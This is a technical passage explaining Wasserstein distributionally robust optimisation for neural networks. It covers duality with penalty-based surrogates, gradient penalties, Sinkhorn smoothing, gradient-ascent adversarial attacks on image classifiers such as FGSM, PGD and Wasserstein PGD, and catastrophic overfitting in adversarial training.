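A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, so a computer cannot search them all. At infinite order, the robust risk already splits into one maximum per training example, but at finite order a shared limit on movement ties the examples together. Replacing that limit with a penalty on movement separates them again. Researchers can also avoid searching for the worst point by using only the gradient of the loss at each example or by averaging over random samples.

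### Charging for movement

Write c(z, zᵢ) for the cost of moving example zᵢ to z. For a Wasserstein distance of order p, this cost is the distance to the power p, and a ball of radius δ allows an average cost of at most b = δᵖ. Now suppose that the adversary has no limit but pays a penalty γ per unit of cost. The most it can gain from example zᵢ is

φ_γ(θ; zᵢ) = the maximum, over z, of ℓ(θ; z) − γ · c(z, zᵢ)

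Sinha and colleagues call this the robust surrogate. It involves only one example. Duality connects the surrogates to the original problem:

robust risk with budget b = the minimum, over γ ≥ 0, of γ · b + the average of φ_γ(θ; zᵢ)

The search over distributions has become a search over one number, γ, with a separate maximum for each example.

Take the loss z²/2, a single data point at 1, and half the squared distance as the cost, so that the budget is δ²/2. The adversary maximises z²/2 − γ(z − 1)²/2. The derivative is zero at z = γ/(γ − 1), where the surrogate is γ/(2(γ − 1)). This works only for γ above 1. At γ = 1 the expression simplifies to z − 1/2, which has no maximum, and a smaller penalty makes moving even cheaper. For δ = 1, the budget is 0.5 and the formula gives:

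| Penalty γ | Worst point | Surrogate | γ · b + surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | none | infinite | infinite |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 3.125 |

The minimum is 2, at γ = 2. This is the true robust risk, because the adversary moves the point from 1 to 2, where the loss is 2. For a general radius δ, the best penalty is γ = 1 + 1/δ and the robust risk is (1 + δ)²/2, so a smaller radius corresponds to a higher penalty. At δ = 0.25, the best γ is 5 and the robust risk is 0.78.

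### Why the formula is exact

One half of the argument shows that every γ gives an upper bound on the robust risk, as the last column of the table illustrates. Any distribution within the budget is reached by some transport plan. The mass that the plan moves from zᵢ to z has loss ℓ(θ; z), which by the definition of the surrogate is at most φ_γ(θ; zᵢ) + γ · c(z, zᵢ). Averaging over the plan shows that the expected loss is at most the average surrogate plus γb.

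We still need to show that some γ makes the bound exact. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) does this by treating the robust risk as a function R(b) of the budget b.

1. R is concave. Take a worst distribution for budget b₁ and another for budget b₂, and mix them half and half. The mixture costs at most (b₁ + b₂)/2, and its expected loss is halfway between R(b₁) and R(b₂). The robust risk at the middle budget is at least that large.
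2. A concave curve lies on or below a straight line that touches it at b. Let γ be the slope of this line. Then R(b′) − γb′ is largest at b′ = b, so R(b) equals γb plus the maximum of R(b′) − γb′ over all budgets b′.
3. That maximum is the most an adversary can gain if it pays γ per unit and has no limit. Without a limit nothing connects the examples, so the adversary picks the best destination for each one separately. The result is the average surrogate.

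So the best γ is the rate at which the robust risk grows with the budget. In the example, R(b) = (1 + √(2b))²/2, and its slope at b = 0.5 is 2.

The argument does not require the loss to be convex or even continuous. The third step is immediate for a finite sample. For general distributions it requires a technical condition, which Zhang and colleagues prove is both necessary and sufficient. Earlier proofs needed stronger assumptions, such as the piecewise concave loss required by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn. Gao and Kleywegt came close to the same generality in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) by constructing nearly worst distributions directly. Duality therefore covers all deep networks, and also classification error, which jumps between 0 and 1. It can fail only when the budget is zero. For example, if the loss is 0 at the data point and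 1 everywhere else, the robust risk is 0 with a budget of zero and 1 with any positive budget.

The dual formula also gives a quick proof of the result for linear classifiers and order-1 balls, which is how Gao and colleagues prove it. The loss of a linear classifier rises by at most L‖w‖∗ per unit of distance. If γ is at least L‖w‖∗, the penalty for moving an example is at least as large as the increase in loss, so the surrogate is the ordinary loss. If γ is smaller, the adversary can make the loss exceed the penalty by any amount by moving the example far enough, so the surrogate is infinite. The minimum is therefore at γ = L‖w‖∗, which gives average loss + δL‖w‖∗.

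For a network, the maximum inside the surrogate is still hard to compute. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021) lists the cases that researchers can solve efficiently: the inputs can move only to a finite list of points, the loss is the largest of finitely many concave functions, the loss comes from a generalised linear model, or the loss is smooth and the penalty is high. A finite list is impractical for images, because even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could only be 0 or 1, the list would have 2^3,072 entries. For most deep networks, only the last case is an option.

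### Fixing the penalty

Sinha and colleagues choose γ in advance and train the network to minimise the average surrogate. Because this objective is an average over examples, like the ordinary training loss, each update needs only a small batch of data. Choosing γ in advance also lets them keep it high enough for the inner maximisation to be easy. The γ that matches a prescribed radius may be too low for that.

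In exchange, the trainer can no longer set the radius, which instead results from training. If zᵢ* is the worst point for example i, the implied budget is the average of c(zᵢ*, zᵢ). At this budget, the robust risk is the average loss at the worst points. With γ = 5 in the example, the point moves by 0.25, so c(zᵢ*, zᵢ) = 0.03125. The robust risk at radius 0.25 is 0.625 + 5 × 0.03125 = 0.78, which is also the loss at 1.25.

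The implied radius depends on θ. Let the loss be az²/2, where a stands in for θ, and set γ = 2. The worst point is then 2/(2 − a). It lies at distance 1 from the data point when a = 1, but only 1/3 when a = 0.5. The same penalty therefore corresponds to a smaller radius as training makes the loss less sensitive to the input. Two networks trained with the same γ may have been trained on perturbations of quite different sizes.

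The two training problems may also have different solutions. By duality, the best θ for a given radius minimises the average surrogate at the best γ for that radius. García Trillos and García Trillos (2021), in *On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the problems are equivalent, up to technical details, if the loss is convex in θ, but may differ otherwise. Deep networks lack this convexity, so the best network for a fixed γ may not be the best for any radius.

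### How high the penalty must be

Let the cost be half the squared Euclidean distance, and suppose that the loss has curvature at most L in the input. This means that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. The gradient of the cost changes by exactly 1 per unit of distance. When z moves by a step s, the penalised loss therefore stays below its tangent by at least

(γ − L) · ‖s‖²/2

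If γ exceeds L, this quantity is positive for every step and the penalised loss is strongly concave, so it has only one peak and gradient ascent converges to it quickly. In the example L = 1, which is why the penalty had to exceed 1. If the cost is the full squared distance, the threshold is L/2.

A high penalty also keeps the worst point close to the training example. Let g be the size of the loss gradient at the example. Moving towards the peak, the slope of the penalised loss starts at g and falls by at least γ − L per unit of distance, so the peak lies within g/(γ − L) of the example. With L = 100, g = 1 and γ = 200, the adversary moves the example by at most 0.01. The guarantee may therefore cover only small radii, and Sinha and colleagues promise only small to moderate robustness.

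When γ is below the threshold, gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum lower than the global one. The computed surrogate is then too small, and γb plus the average computed surrogate may no longer be an upper bound on the robust risk.

The argument also depends on the norm. The squared max-norm distance measures only the largest change in any coordinate. The adversary can change the other coordinates by smaller amounts without increasing this distance, so no penalty on distance, however high, removes the loss's upward curvature in those directions. The guarantee therefore does not cover a max-norm limit, the most common threat model for images.

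### Networks with rectified linear units

A rectified linear unit changes slope abruptly at zero, so a network built from such units generally has no finite L. The loss from the first section shows what can happen:

max(0, x) + 5 · max(0, −x − 0.5)

With a training input of 0.1 and γ = 2, the penalised loss has a peak of 0.35 at x = 0.6 and a much higher peak of 3.25 at x = −2.4. Gradient ascent from 0.1 reaches the lower one. At γ = 10 only one peak remains, at x = 0.2. Inputs near a kink need a higher γ. For an input a small distance a to the left of 0, a second peak remains until γ reaches 1/a, so no single γ leaves only one peak for every input.

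Sinha and colleagues' NP-hardness result for such networks also applies to the robust surrogate. A network with k such units has up to 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive units, and its output is linear in the input within each combination. An exact search may have to compare a vast number of these combinations. The result concerns the hardest networks, so the problem may still be easy for a particular network.

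The Wasserstein problem can be solved exactly for some restricted networks. Training a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units is equivalent to a convex problem. Pallage and Lesage-Landry (2024), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks*, use this result to derive an exact and tractable version of the order-1 Wasserstein problem for regression with such networks. A standard solver can find its global optimum. The method does not extend to deeper networks.

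For deep networks, Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activation functions such as the exponential linear unit, which equals x above zero and exp(x) − 1 below. Its slope is continuous at zero, and its curvature never exceeds 1. With a network of these units on MNIST, they found that the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training examples at their chosen penalty. They suggest checking this condition approximately by computing the second derivatives of the loss at each example, but this doesn't cover the rest of the path to the worst point. Smooth units also don't guarantee a small L, because curvature can build up over many layers.

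### Using only the slope of the loss

The second route avoids the search. As the previous section explained, the robust risk at a small radius is approximately the average loss plus δG, where G is an average of the gradient norms. For orders from 2 to infinity, a bound on the curvature also limits the error. If the adversary moves an example by u, the slope predicts the change in loss to within L‖u‖²/2. At these orders, the average of ‖u‖² is at most δ², and so

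the robust risk differs from average loss + δG by at most Lδ²/2

García Trillos and García Trillos prove that the approximation's error is of order δ², with a single bound that holds for all θ. A network that minimises the approximation therefore has a robust risk within order δ² of the lowest possible. In the running example, the slope at 1 is 1, so the approximation is 0.5 + δ.

| Radius δ | True robust risk | First-order value | Share of the increase missed |
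|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.605 | 0.6 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.781 | 0.75 | 11% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 50% |

The error here is exactly δ²/2, the largest that the bound allows.

Training on the approximation is a form of regularisation that penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so it favours networks whose loss changes little when the data change. Gao and colleagues note that deep-learning researchers were already using such penalties as a heuristic in adversarial training and in generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic data. The expansion gives a reason for this practice and shows which norm and kind of average match a given ambiguity set.

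Minimising the penalty requires knowing how the input gradient changes with the parameters θ. Double backpropagation computes this by differentiating first with respect to the input and then with respect to θ. García Trillos and García Trillos study residual networks, in which each layer adds a small change to its input, and model very deep ones as differential equations. They find that the penalty increases the number of variables only by a factor that does not depend on the dimension of the data.

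The order of the distance affects how easily one can train with small batches. A random batch gives an unbiased estimate of G at infinite order but not at order 2, where batches of one example from the earlier pair of gradient norms, 1 and 3, give 2 on average instead of 2.24. Fixing γ removes this bias. With half the squared distance as the cost, the surrogate is approximately the ordinary loss plus g²/(2γ), and the penalty is again a plain average over examples. In the running example, this approximation gives 0.6 at γ = 5 and 0.75 at γ = 2, while the true surrogate is 0.625 and 1 respectively.

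### Where the slope misleads

The loss can rise steeply near a training example even when its gradient at the example is small. At x = −0.2, the loss max(0, x) + 5 · max(0, −x − 0.5) is flat, so the first-order penalty is zero at every radius, but moving 0.5 to the left raises the loss from 0 to 1. Training can make the problem worse, because it can reduce the penalty by flattening the loss at the training examples while leaving it steep around them.

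The δ² error bound requires bounded second derivatives, so it does not apply to networks of rectified linear units. For these networks, Bai and colleagues assume only that the loss has a bounded slope, and their result is weaker. The error becomes negligible compared with δ as δ goes to zero, but the theorem gives no bound at a particular radius such as 8/255. They propose two ways of training networks with the approximation but did not test either.

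Below order 2, the adversary can move a few examples very far, and the average squared movement can greatly exceed δ². Limits on pixel values cause an error in the other direction, because the formula counts moves that the adversary cannot make. For example, a black pixel cannot become darker, even if the gradient points that way. This matters for MNIST, where most of each image is black.

### Smoothing the maximum

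The third route keeps the penalty γ but replaces the maximum with a smooth average that gives large values more weight. For numbers v₁, …, vₘ and a temperature t, this average is

t · log(mean of exp(vⱼ/t))

For the numbers 0, 1 and 2, t log(mean(exp(x/t))) is 1.03 at temperature t = 10, 1.31 at t = 1 and 1.89 at t = 0.1. The value moves from near the mean to near the maximum as the temperature falls.

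Wang and colleagues show that this smoothing corresponds exactly to a different ambiguity set. The Sinkhorn distance is the lowest total of the average transport cost and ε times the relative entropy of the transport plan. Relative entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the plan from one that draws every destination at random from a reference distribution ν, regardless of where the example started. If ν is continuous, sending an example to a single point has infinite relative entropy, so the adversary has to spread each example out. For a Sinkhorn ball with budget b, the robust risk is

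the minimum, over γ ≥ 0, of γb + the average, over examples, of γε · log E[exp((ℓ(θ; z) − γ · c(z, zᵢ))/(γε))]

where z comes from ν. As ε goes to zero, the expression approaches the Wasserstein formula, provided that ν covers the whole input space.

With n training examples, a Wasserstein ball has a worst distribution on at most n + 1 points, whereas the Sinkhorn worst distribution covers the whole support of ν. Wang and colleagues consider the Sinkhorn distribution more plausible when the true distribution is continuous. This is a good argument for using it to model natural variation, but a weaker one for modelling attacks, because an attacker can submit the single most damaging image.

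With half the squared distance as the cost and ν uniform over the whole space, the computation has a simple interpretation. The computer adds Gaussian noise of variance ε to each example and averages exp(loss/(γε)) over the noisy copies. The formula then uses a budget adjusted for the noise. If this adjusted budget is zero, the only distribution left in the set is the training data with noise added. For the loss z²/2 and the data point 1, this version of the surrogate is

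γ/(2(γ − 1)) + (γε/2) · log(γ/(γ − 1))

With γ = 2 and ε = 0.1, it is 1.07 instead of 1. It is still infinite for γ ≤ 1, so smoothing does not help when the loss grows too fast.

### Sampling in many dimensions

Implementations replace the expected value with an average over m random samples, as in *Entropic smoothing and gradient approximation for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization* (2025). Because the logarithm is concave, the resulting estimate of the surrogate is too small on average. The error can be large at low temperatures, when a few rare samples dominate the average.

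Finding the best γ is comparatively easy. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) shows that, for fixed θ, a smoothed objective of this kind is convex in γ. If the loss is bounded and the budget exceeds a bound on the average transport cost of the noise, the best γ also lies below a known limit.

The budget condition severely limits the noise in high dimensions. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of D coordinates uses σ²D/2 of the budget on average. A Euclidean radius of 0.5 corresponds to a budget of 0.125, so for a CIFAR-10 image with D = 3,072, σ must be below about 0.009. At that limit, a typical noisy copy lies almost 0.5 from the original but moves only about 0.009 along any particular direction, including the most harmful one. Only about one draw in 3.5 million moves the image more than 0.045 (five standard deviations)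 in the harmful direction, whereas gradient ascent can follow that direction directly.

### A nested algorithm for Sinkhorn sets

The logarithm also makes training harder, because small batches give biased gradients. Wang and colleagues developed a method that controls this bias for losses convex in θ. Yang, Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Nested Stochastic Gradient Descent for Sinkhorn Distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization*, fix γ and extend the approach to non-convex losses. They also allow other f-divergences in place of relative entropy. Their dual has an extra number η for each example, and the surrogate becomes

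the minimum, over η, of η + γε · E[f*((ℓ(θ; z) − γ · c(z, zᵢ) − η)/(γε))]

Here f* is the convex conjugate of f, defined as f*(y) = the maximum of sy − f(s) over s ≥ 0. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, f*(y) = exp(y) − 1, and the minimum over η is the log-mean-exponential from before. The expected value is no longer inside a logarithm, so for a given η a small batch gives an unbiased gradient. Each training step has three parts:

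1. Draw one training example.
2. With θ fixed, adjust η by stochastic gradient descent, using new samples from ν at each step. Keep the η with the smallest estimated gradient.
3. Draw another batch from ν, weight each sample's loss gradient by the derivative of f*, and update θ.

With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the weights grow exponentially with the penalised loss, so the most harmful samples influence θ the most. The inner loop takes little computation because η is a single number. The algorithm needs on the order of 1/τ⁴ stochastic gradients to bring the gradient norm of the objective below τ, regardless of the number of training examples or parameters.

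The theory assumes that the loss is smooth in θ and that f* has bounded curvature. Yang and colleagues name both chi-square and Kullback–Leibler as suitable divergences, but for Kullback–Leibler f* is an exponential, which has unbounded curvature, so using it requires an extra limit on the loss.

They tested the method on MNIST with LeNet, a small convolutional network, and perturbed the test images by repeated gradient steps with a max-norm limit of 0.35. Accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 79.5% for training with an f-divergence penalty and 54.6% for ordinary training. These figures are weak evidence of robustness. Yang and colleagues say they generated the attacks during model initialisation, so the perturbations may not have targeted the trained networks. The 54.6% for ordinary training also looks too high, since a single, smaller gradient step lowered the accuracy of Goodfellow and colleagues'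 maxout network far more.

Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, notes two drawbacks of working with the dual. The convergence theory often requires bounded losses, and the dual yields the worst distribution only indirectly. Wang's algorithms draw samples from the worst distribution during training, so they can also generate stress tests.

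### Choosing between the routes

| Route | Main assumptions | Work per example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duality with the best γ for a given radius | Almost none for the formula; an inner problem that the computer can solve | A search for the worst point, repeated as γ changes | Nothing, if every search succeeds |
| Duality with a fixed γ above the curvature | Smooth loss; a strongly convex cost, such as squared Euclidean distance | One concave maximisation | Control over the radius, and often large radii |
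| First-order expansion | Small radius; bounded curvature and order 2 or higher for the δ² error bound | One input gradient and its derivative with respect to θ | Everything about the loss except its value and slope at the example |
| Entropic smoothing | A suitable reference distribution; a loss that does not grow too fast | Many loss evaluations at random points | The single worst point |

For a smooth network and a small radius, a fixed γ above the curvature is the safest choice, because gradient ascent then reliably finds the worst point. The first-order penalty is simpler and needs no search, but it can be trusted only where the loss is nearly linear over the whole radius. Smoothing suits low-dimensional data, or shifts that resemble random noise. None of these methods gives an efficient and exact answer for a large ReLU network at the usual threat radii. The usual compromise in that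 case is to keep the maximum and search for it by gradient ascent, which may not find it.

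## Finding the worst inputs by gradient ascent

The usual way to look for the worst input is to start at an image and follow the gradient of the loss uphill. Backpropagation, which computes gradients with respect to the parameters during training, can also compute the gradient with respect to the input. The loss at any allowed input the search finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a harmful input may exist even if the search doesn't find one.

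### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step. It treats the loss as linear around x, so a move u changes the loss by ∇·u, and the best move is the same as for a linear model. If the max norm limits the move to δ, every coordinate changes by δ in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + δ · sign(∇)

If the Euclidean norm limits the move, the step is δ∇/‖∇‖₂.

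The linear prediction can be badly wrong when the loss curves. Suppose that moving every pixel value by t/255 in the direction of its gradient sign raises the loss by t(8 − t)/16. The slope at t = 0 is 0.5, so for δ = 8/255 the linear prediction is an increase of 4. But the loss peaks at t = 4, where it has risen by 1, and is back at its starting value at t = 8. FGSM moves to t = 8 in a single step, so it doesn't increase the loss.

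### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps of size α and computes a new gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = proj(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₖ))

The method is called "descent" because it lowers the negative of the loss. The projection, proj, returns the input to the allowed set. For a max-norm limit, it clips each pixel value to within δ of the original and to the range 0 to 1. The Euclidean version steps along ∇ₖ/‖∇ₖ‖₂ and shrinks the total perturbation to length δ if it is longer. In the example, steps of 2/255 take the search to t = 2 and then to the peak at t = 4, where the slope is zero.

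The step size α and the number of steps K have to suit the radius. Starting from the original image, K steps can change a pixel value by at most Kα, so three steps of 2/255 cannot reach the edge of a ball of radius 8/255. If the steps are too long, the search can miss a peak. With α = 8/255 in the example, it would jump back and forth between t = 0 and t = 8. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with ten steps takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. More steps are practical in testing. Bai and colleagues used 50, which took between 1 and 12 hours per attack on a single GPU.

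Restarts help when the loss has several peaks. The attacker runs the search from several random points in the ball and keeps the worst result. The first section's example had the loss max(0, x) + 5 · max(0, −x − 0.5), a training input of 0.1 and δ = 1. Only starting points below −0.5 lead to the worst case at −0.9, and they make up 20% of the allowed interval. Another 25% of the interval is flat, so a search that starts there never moves. Ten random starts find the worst case with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. For an image with thousands of pixel values, the share of good starting points may be far smaller, and nobody knows it in advance.

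### Ascent with a penalty

If a penalty γ replaces the hard limit, each step follows the gradient of the loss minus the gradient of the transport cost. With half the squared Euclidean distance as the cost and step size η, the update is

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + η · (∇ₖ − γ(zₖ − zᵢ))

The last term pulls the point back towards the training example zᵢ, more strongly the farther it has moved, so the method needs no projection onto a ball. For the loss z²/2, a data point at 1 and γ = 5, the worst point is 1.25. With η = 0.1, the search goes from 1 to 1.1, 1.16 and 1.196, and each step closes 40% of the remaining gap. With η above 0.5, each step would overshoot by more than the last. If the loss has curvature at most L, a step size of 1/(γ + L) is safe, so a higher penalty needs smaller steps. Sinha and colleagues start at the training example and take 15 steps. In their experiment on synthetic data, the step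 size at step k is 1/√k.

When γ is too low for the penalised loss to have a single peak, separate searches can also incur unnecessary transport cost. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give an example in the plane where the loss has two long hills, centred at (6, 2) and (−6, −2), and the penalty is 3 per unit of squared distance. From (−1, 1), gradient ascent climbs the right-hand hill and stops near (2.2, 2.0). From (1, −1), it climbs the left-hand hill and stops near (−4.0, −2.0). The squared distances add up to about 37, but if the points exchanged destinations, the sum would be about 28. The total loss would stay the same, so the exchange would improve the adversary's penalised objective by about 26.

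Multi-start particle ascent alternates between taking gradient steps for a whole batch and reassigning destinations among the examples to minimise the total transport cost. The reassignment removes crossings, where examples could lower the total cost by exchanging destinations. Crossings do not occur in one dimension if the steps are small enough. In higher dimensions, removing them does not guarantee the best solution, because all the points may still have missed the highest peak. If labels are fixed, only examples with the same label can exchange destinations.

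### Moving each input by a different amount

In a Wasserstein ball of finite order, the adversary can move some inputs farther than others. Bai and colleagues turn the first-order formula for the best attack into a repeated update, which they call Wasserstein PGD:

xᵢ ← proj(xᵢ + α · (gᵢ/G)^(q−1) · hᵢ)

As before, gᵢ is the dual norm of the gradient ∇ᵢ for input i, G = (average of gᵢ^q)^(1/q), and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The direction hᵢ is the move of size 1 that raises the loss fastest. It is sign(∇ᵢ) for the max norm and ∇ᵢ/‖∇ᵢ‖₂ for the Euclidean norm.

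At infinite order, q is 1 and the exponent q − 1 is zero, so the middle factor equals 1 and every input moves by the same amount. With the max norm, the update is then the PGD update, and a single step with α = δ is FGSM.

At order 2, the exponent is 1 and the moves are proportional to the gradient norms. Take three inputs with gradient norms 1, 2 and 2, and let δ = 0.1. Then G = √((1 + 4 + 4)/3) = 1.732, and a single step of size δ gives these moves:

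| | Norm 1 | Norm 2 | Norm 2 | First-order rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite order | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.167 |
| Order 2 | 0.058 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.173 |

The squares of the order-2 moves average 0.01, which is exactly the budget δ². The attack gains only 4% more than it would with moves of equal size, because the gradient norms are similar.

After each step, the projection returns the whole data set to the Wasserstein ball. It computes the order-p average of the perturbation sizes and, if this exceeds δ, shrinks every perturbation by the same factor. The Wasserstein distance is defined by the matching between original and attacked images that gives the smallest average distance, as in the example with the crossed paths. Finding that matching takes a lot of computation, so Bai and colleagues always match each image with its own perturbed version. This can only overestimate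 the distance, so the attack stays within the ball but may perturb the images less than δ allows.

One gradient step is often too crude, for the same reason that FGSM is. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) applies the first-order attack to networks that choose trades to offset financial risk, and warns that the approximation may not fully explore the possible attacks.

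### Choosing the loss for the attack

Attackers usually want to reduce accuracy, but accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so they increase a smoother loss instead. The standard training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. However, the perturbation that raises cross-entropy the most may not cause an error, even when another would. Suppose the first of three classes is correct, and one perturbation gives the classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, while another gives them 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The first perturbation has the higher cross-entropy, 0.92 against 0.80, but only the second causes an error.

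A distributional attack can also waste its budget, which all the images share. Cross-entropy keeps rising after an image has crossed the decision boundary, and its gradient is often largest for images the network already misclassifies. Moving those images cannot lower accuracy, and it leaves less budget for the others.

A common alternative is the difference of logits ratio. Logits are the network's raw scores before it converts them into probabilities. Let z_y be the score of the correct class, m the highest score of any other class, and s₁ and s₃ the highest and third-highest scores overall. The loss is

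−(z_y − m)/(s₁ − s₃)

With scores of 5, 3 and 1, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −0.5 if the first class is correct and +0.5 if the second is. Multiplying all the scores by 10 leaves the loss unchanged, so a network cannot weaken the gradient just by producing larger scores. But the loss can keep increasing after an image has crossed the decision boundary. Bai and colleagues therefore set it to zero for every misclassified image and call the result the rectified loss.

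Suppose the network already misclassifies the last image in the three-input example. The rectified loss then gives that image a gradient of zero. If the other two gradient norms are still 1 and 2, the order-2 moves become 0.077, 0.155 and 0. The four ninths of the squared budget previously spent on the misclassified image is now split between the other two.

The table completes the earlier comparison of RobustBench networks on CIFAR-10 by giving their average accuracy under each loss. The pointwise results come from AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and the other rows use 50 steps of Wasserstein PGD at order 2.

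| Attack | Max norm, δ = 8/255 | Euclidean norm, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Order 2, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| Order 2, logit ratio | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| Order 2, rectified logit ratio | 45.46% | 61.69% |

Like the cross-entropy result of 61.32%, the 79.00% reflects a poor search. Someone who ran only the attack with the unrectified logit ratio would have greatly overestimated these networks' robustness.

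The averages also hide large differences between networks. Two networks had almost the same accuracy under the pointwise max-norm attack, 66.6% and 66.1%, but fell to 48.0% and 59.3% respectively under the order-2 attack with the rectified loss.

### Choosing which images to move

Even with the rectified loss, Wasserstein PGD divides its budget among images according to gradient norms, which are only a rough guide to how far each image is from being misclassified. If those distances were known, the best attack on accuracy would start with the images closest to being misclassified. Suppose that a network classifies four images correctly, that their distances to the nearest error are 0.06, 0.08, 0.2 and 0.4, and that δ = 0.1 at order 2. The total squared budget is 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. Causing errors on the first two images uses 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01, which leaves 0.03. The third would take 0.2²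 = 0.04, so the adversary moves three quarters of that image's probability and leaves the rest in place. Accuracy falls to 31%, compared with 50% if the adversary has to move whole images.

In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) use this principle to build an attack. They search for misclassified inputs near each image and bring them closer to the original by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval. They then calculate how much probability to send to each candidate. At order 2, the attack lowered accuracy more than Wasserstein PGD on every network they tested, and it ran faster than a version that used Wasserstein PGD to find the candidates. In a large test set, the best solution needs to split the probability of at most one image, so most of the improvement probably comes from the better search and from choosing which images to attack.

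Le and colleagues also prove that ranking networks by their robust cross-entropy can be seriously misleading. For example, two binary classifiers could each have outputs that stay constant within the ball around each image. The first gives the right class a probability of 0.501 on every image, so it makes no errors and has a cross-entropy of 0.691. The second gives the right class 0.499 on 90% of the images and 0.999 on the rest. Its cross-entropy is lower, at 0.626, but it gets 90% of the images wrong. The loss itself causes this problem, so a perfect search for the worst inputs would not remove it.

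### Sharing the budget between batches

Each training step uses only a small batch of images, but G and the limit on movement depend on the whole training set. Giving every batch the same budget δ would weaken the adversary, because it could no longer shift budget from one batch to another. With one image per batch, the attack would become pointwise.

Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, give each batch B its own budget:

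δ_B = δ · G_B/G

where G_B is the same average of gradient norms within the batch. In the earlier example, put the input with gradient norm 1 in one batch and the two inputs with norm 2 in another. Their budgets are 0.058 and 0.115, which reproduces the order-2 attack on all three inputs together. If θ did not change, the batch attacks would together respect the overall limit.

But θ changes after every batch, and recomputing G on all the images each time would take too long. At the start of each batch, the method estimates G on a random 10% of the training set and uses the result to update a moving average. It then runs 20 steps of Wasserstein PGD within the batch, with step size δ/20. If the moving average is too low, the batches receive too much budget and the attack exceeds its limit. The attack uses the rectified loss, but the parameter update uses cross-entropy, because the rectified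 loss is flat for misclassified images and so provides no gradient for correcting them.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Because PGD requires several gradient computations per training update, researchers have often trained networks with single-step attacks instead. This can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network still resists the single-step attack but its accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to almost zero.

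*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) documents catastrophic overfitting in a ResNet18 network trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at δ = 8/255. In one epoch (a pass through the training data), accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, with most of the drop occurring within 75 batches. In a run with more frequent measurements, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The training loss did not reveal the problem either.

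Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found in *SORA* that the failed network had overfitted to the size of the training perturbation. Its accuracy under FGSM was low at a step size of 2/255 but high at 6/255. The earlier curve t(8 − t)/16 similarly rises and then falls. Training on perturbations of exactly 8/255 can lower the loss at t = 8 but leave a peak at smaller t, which PGD can find with its shorter steps.

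Several measurements can reveal the problem:

- Accuracy under FGSM rises sharply, sometimes above accuracy on unaltered images.
- Accuracy under a longer PGD attack falls. Very short attacks can mislead, since in Pan's experiment accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% during the collapse.
- The directions of the FGSM and PGD perturbations stop agreeing. In Pan's runs, their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.79 to 0.32 in the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse.

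Measuring PGD directions throughout training takes a lot of computation, so Teymourian and colleagues instead compare the input gradients before and after the attack step. This adds negligible computation because training already produces almost everything needed. In one run, the similarity between the two gradients began to fall at batch 3775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

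The simplest remedy is to add random noise to the image before the gradient step, so that the network does not always see perturbations of the same size and direction. Some methods instead penalise differences between gradients at different points in the ball, which keeps the loss closer to linear. Others change the length of the step. SORA, developed by Teymourian and colleagues, uses the slope before and after a step to estimate where the loss peaks. If a step of length α₀ reduces the slope to a fraction v of its original value, a parabola with the same slopes peaks at α₀/(1 − v). In the example, the slope falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after a step of 2/255, so v = 0.5 and the estimate is 4/255, exactly where the loss peaks. SORA keeps a moving average of v and, for each pixel value, draws a random step between zero and the resulting estimate, up to a fixed maximum. With the same settings throughout,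 it avoided catastrophic overfitting on all the data sets and architectures they tested.

Pan instead intervenes in the parameters, keeping a running average of θ over training and resetting θ to this average when validation accuracy under PGD drops too far below its best value. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, but none did with them, and accuracy under AutoAttack was then 50.45%. Resets do not fix plain FGSM training, because the average also drifts towards the failed solution. The method also depends on terms in the training loss that keep the network's outputs on original and attacked images close together.

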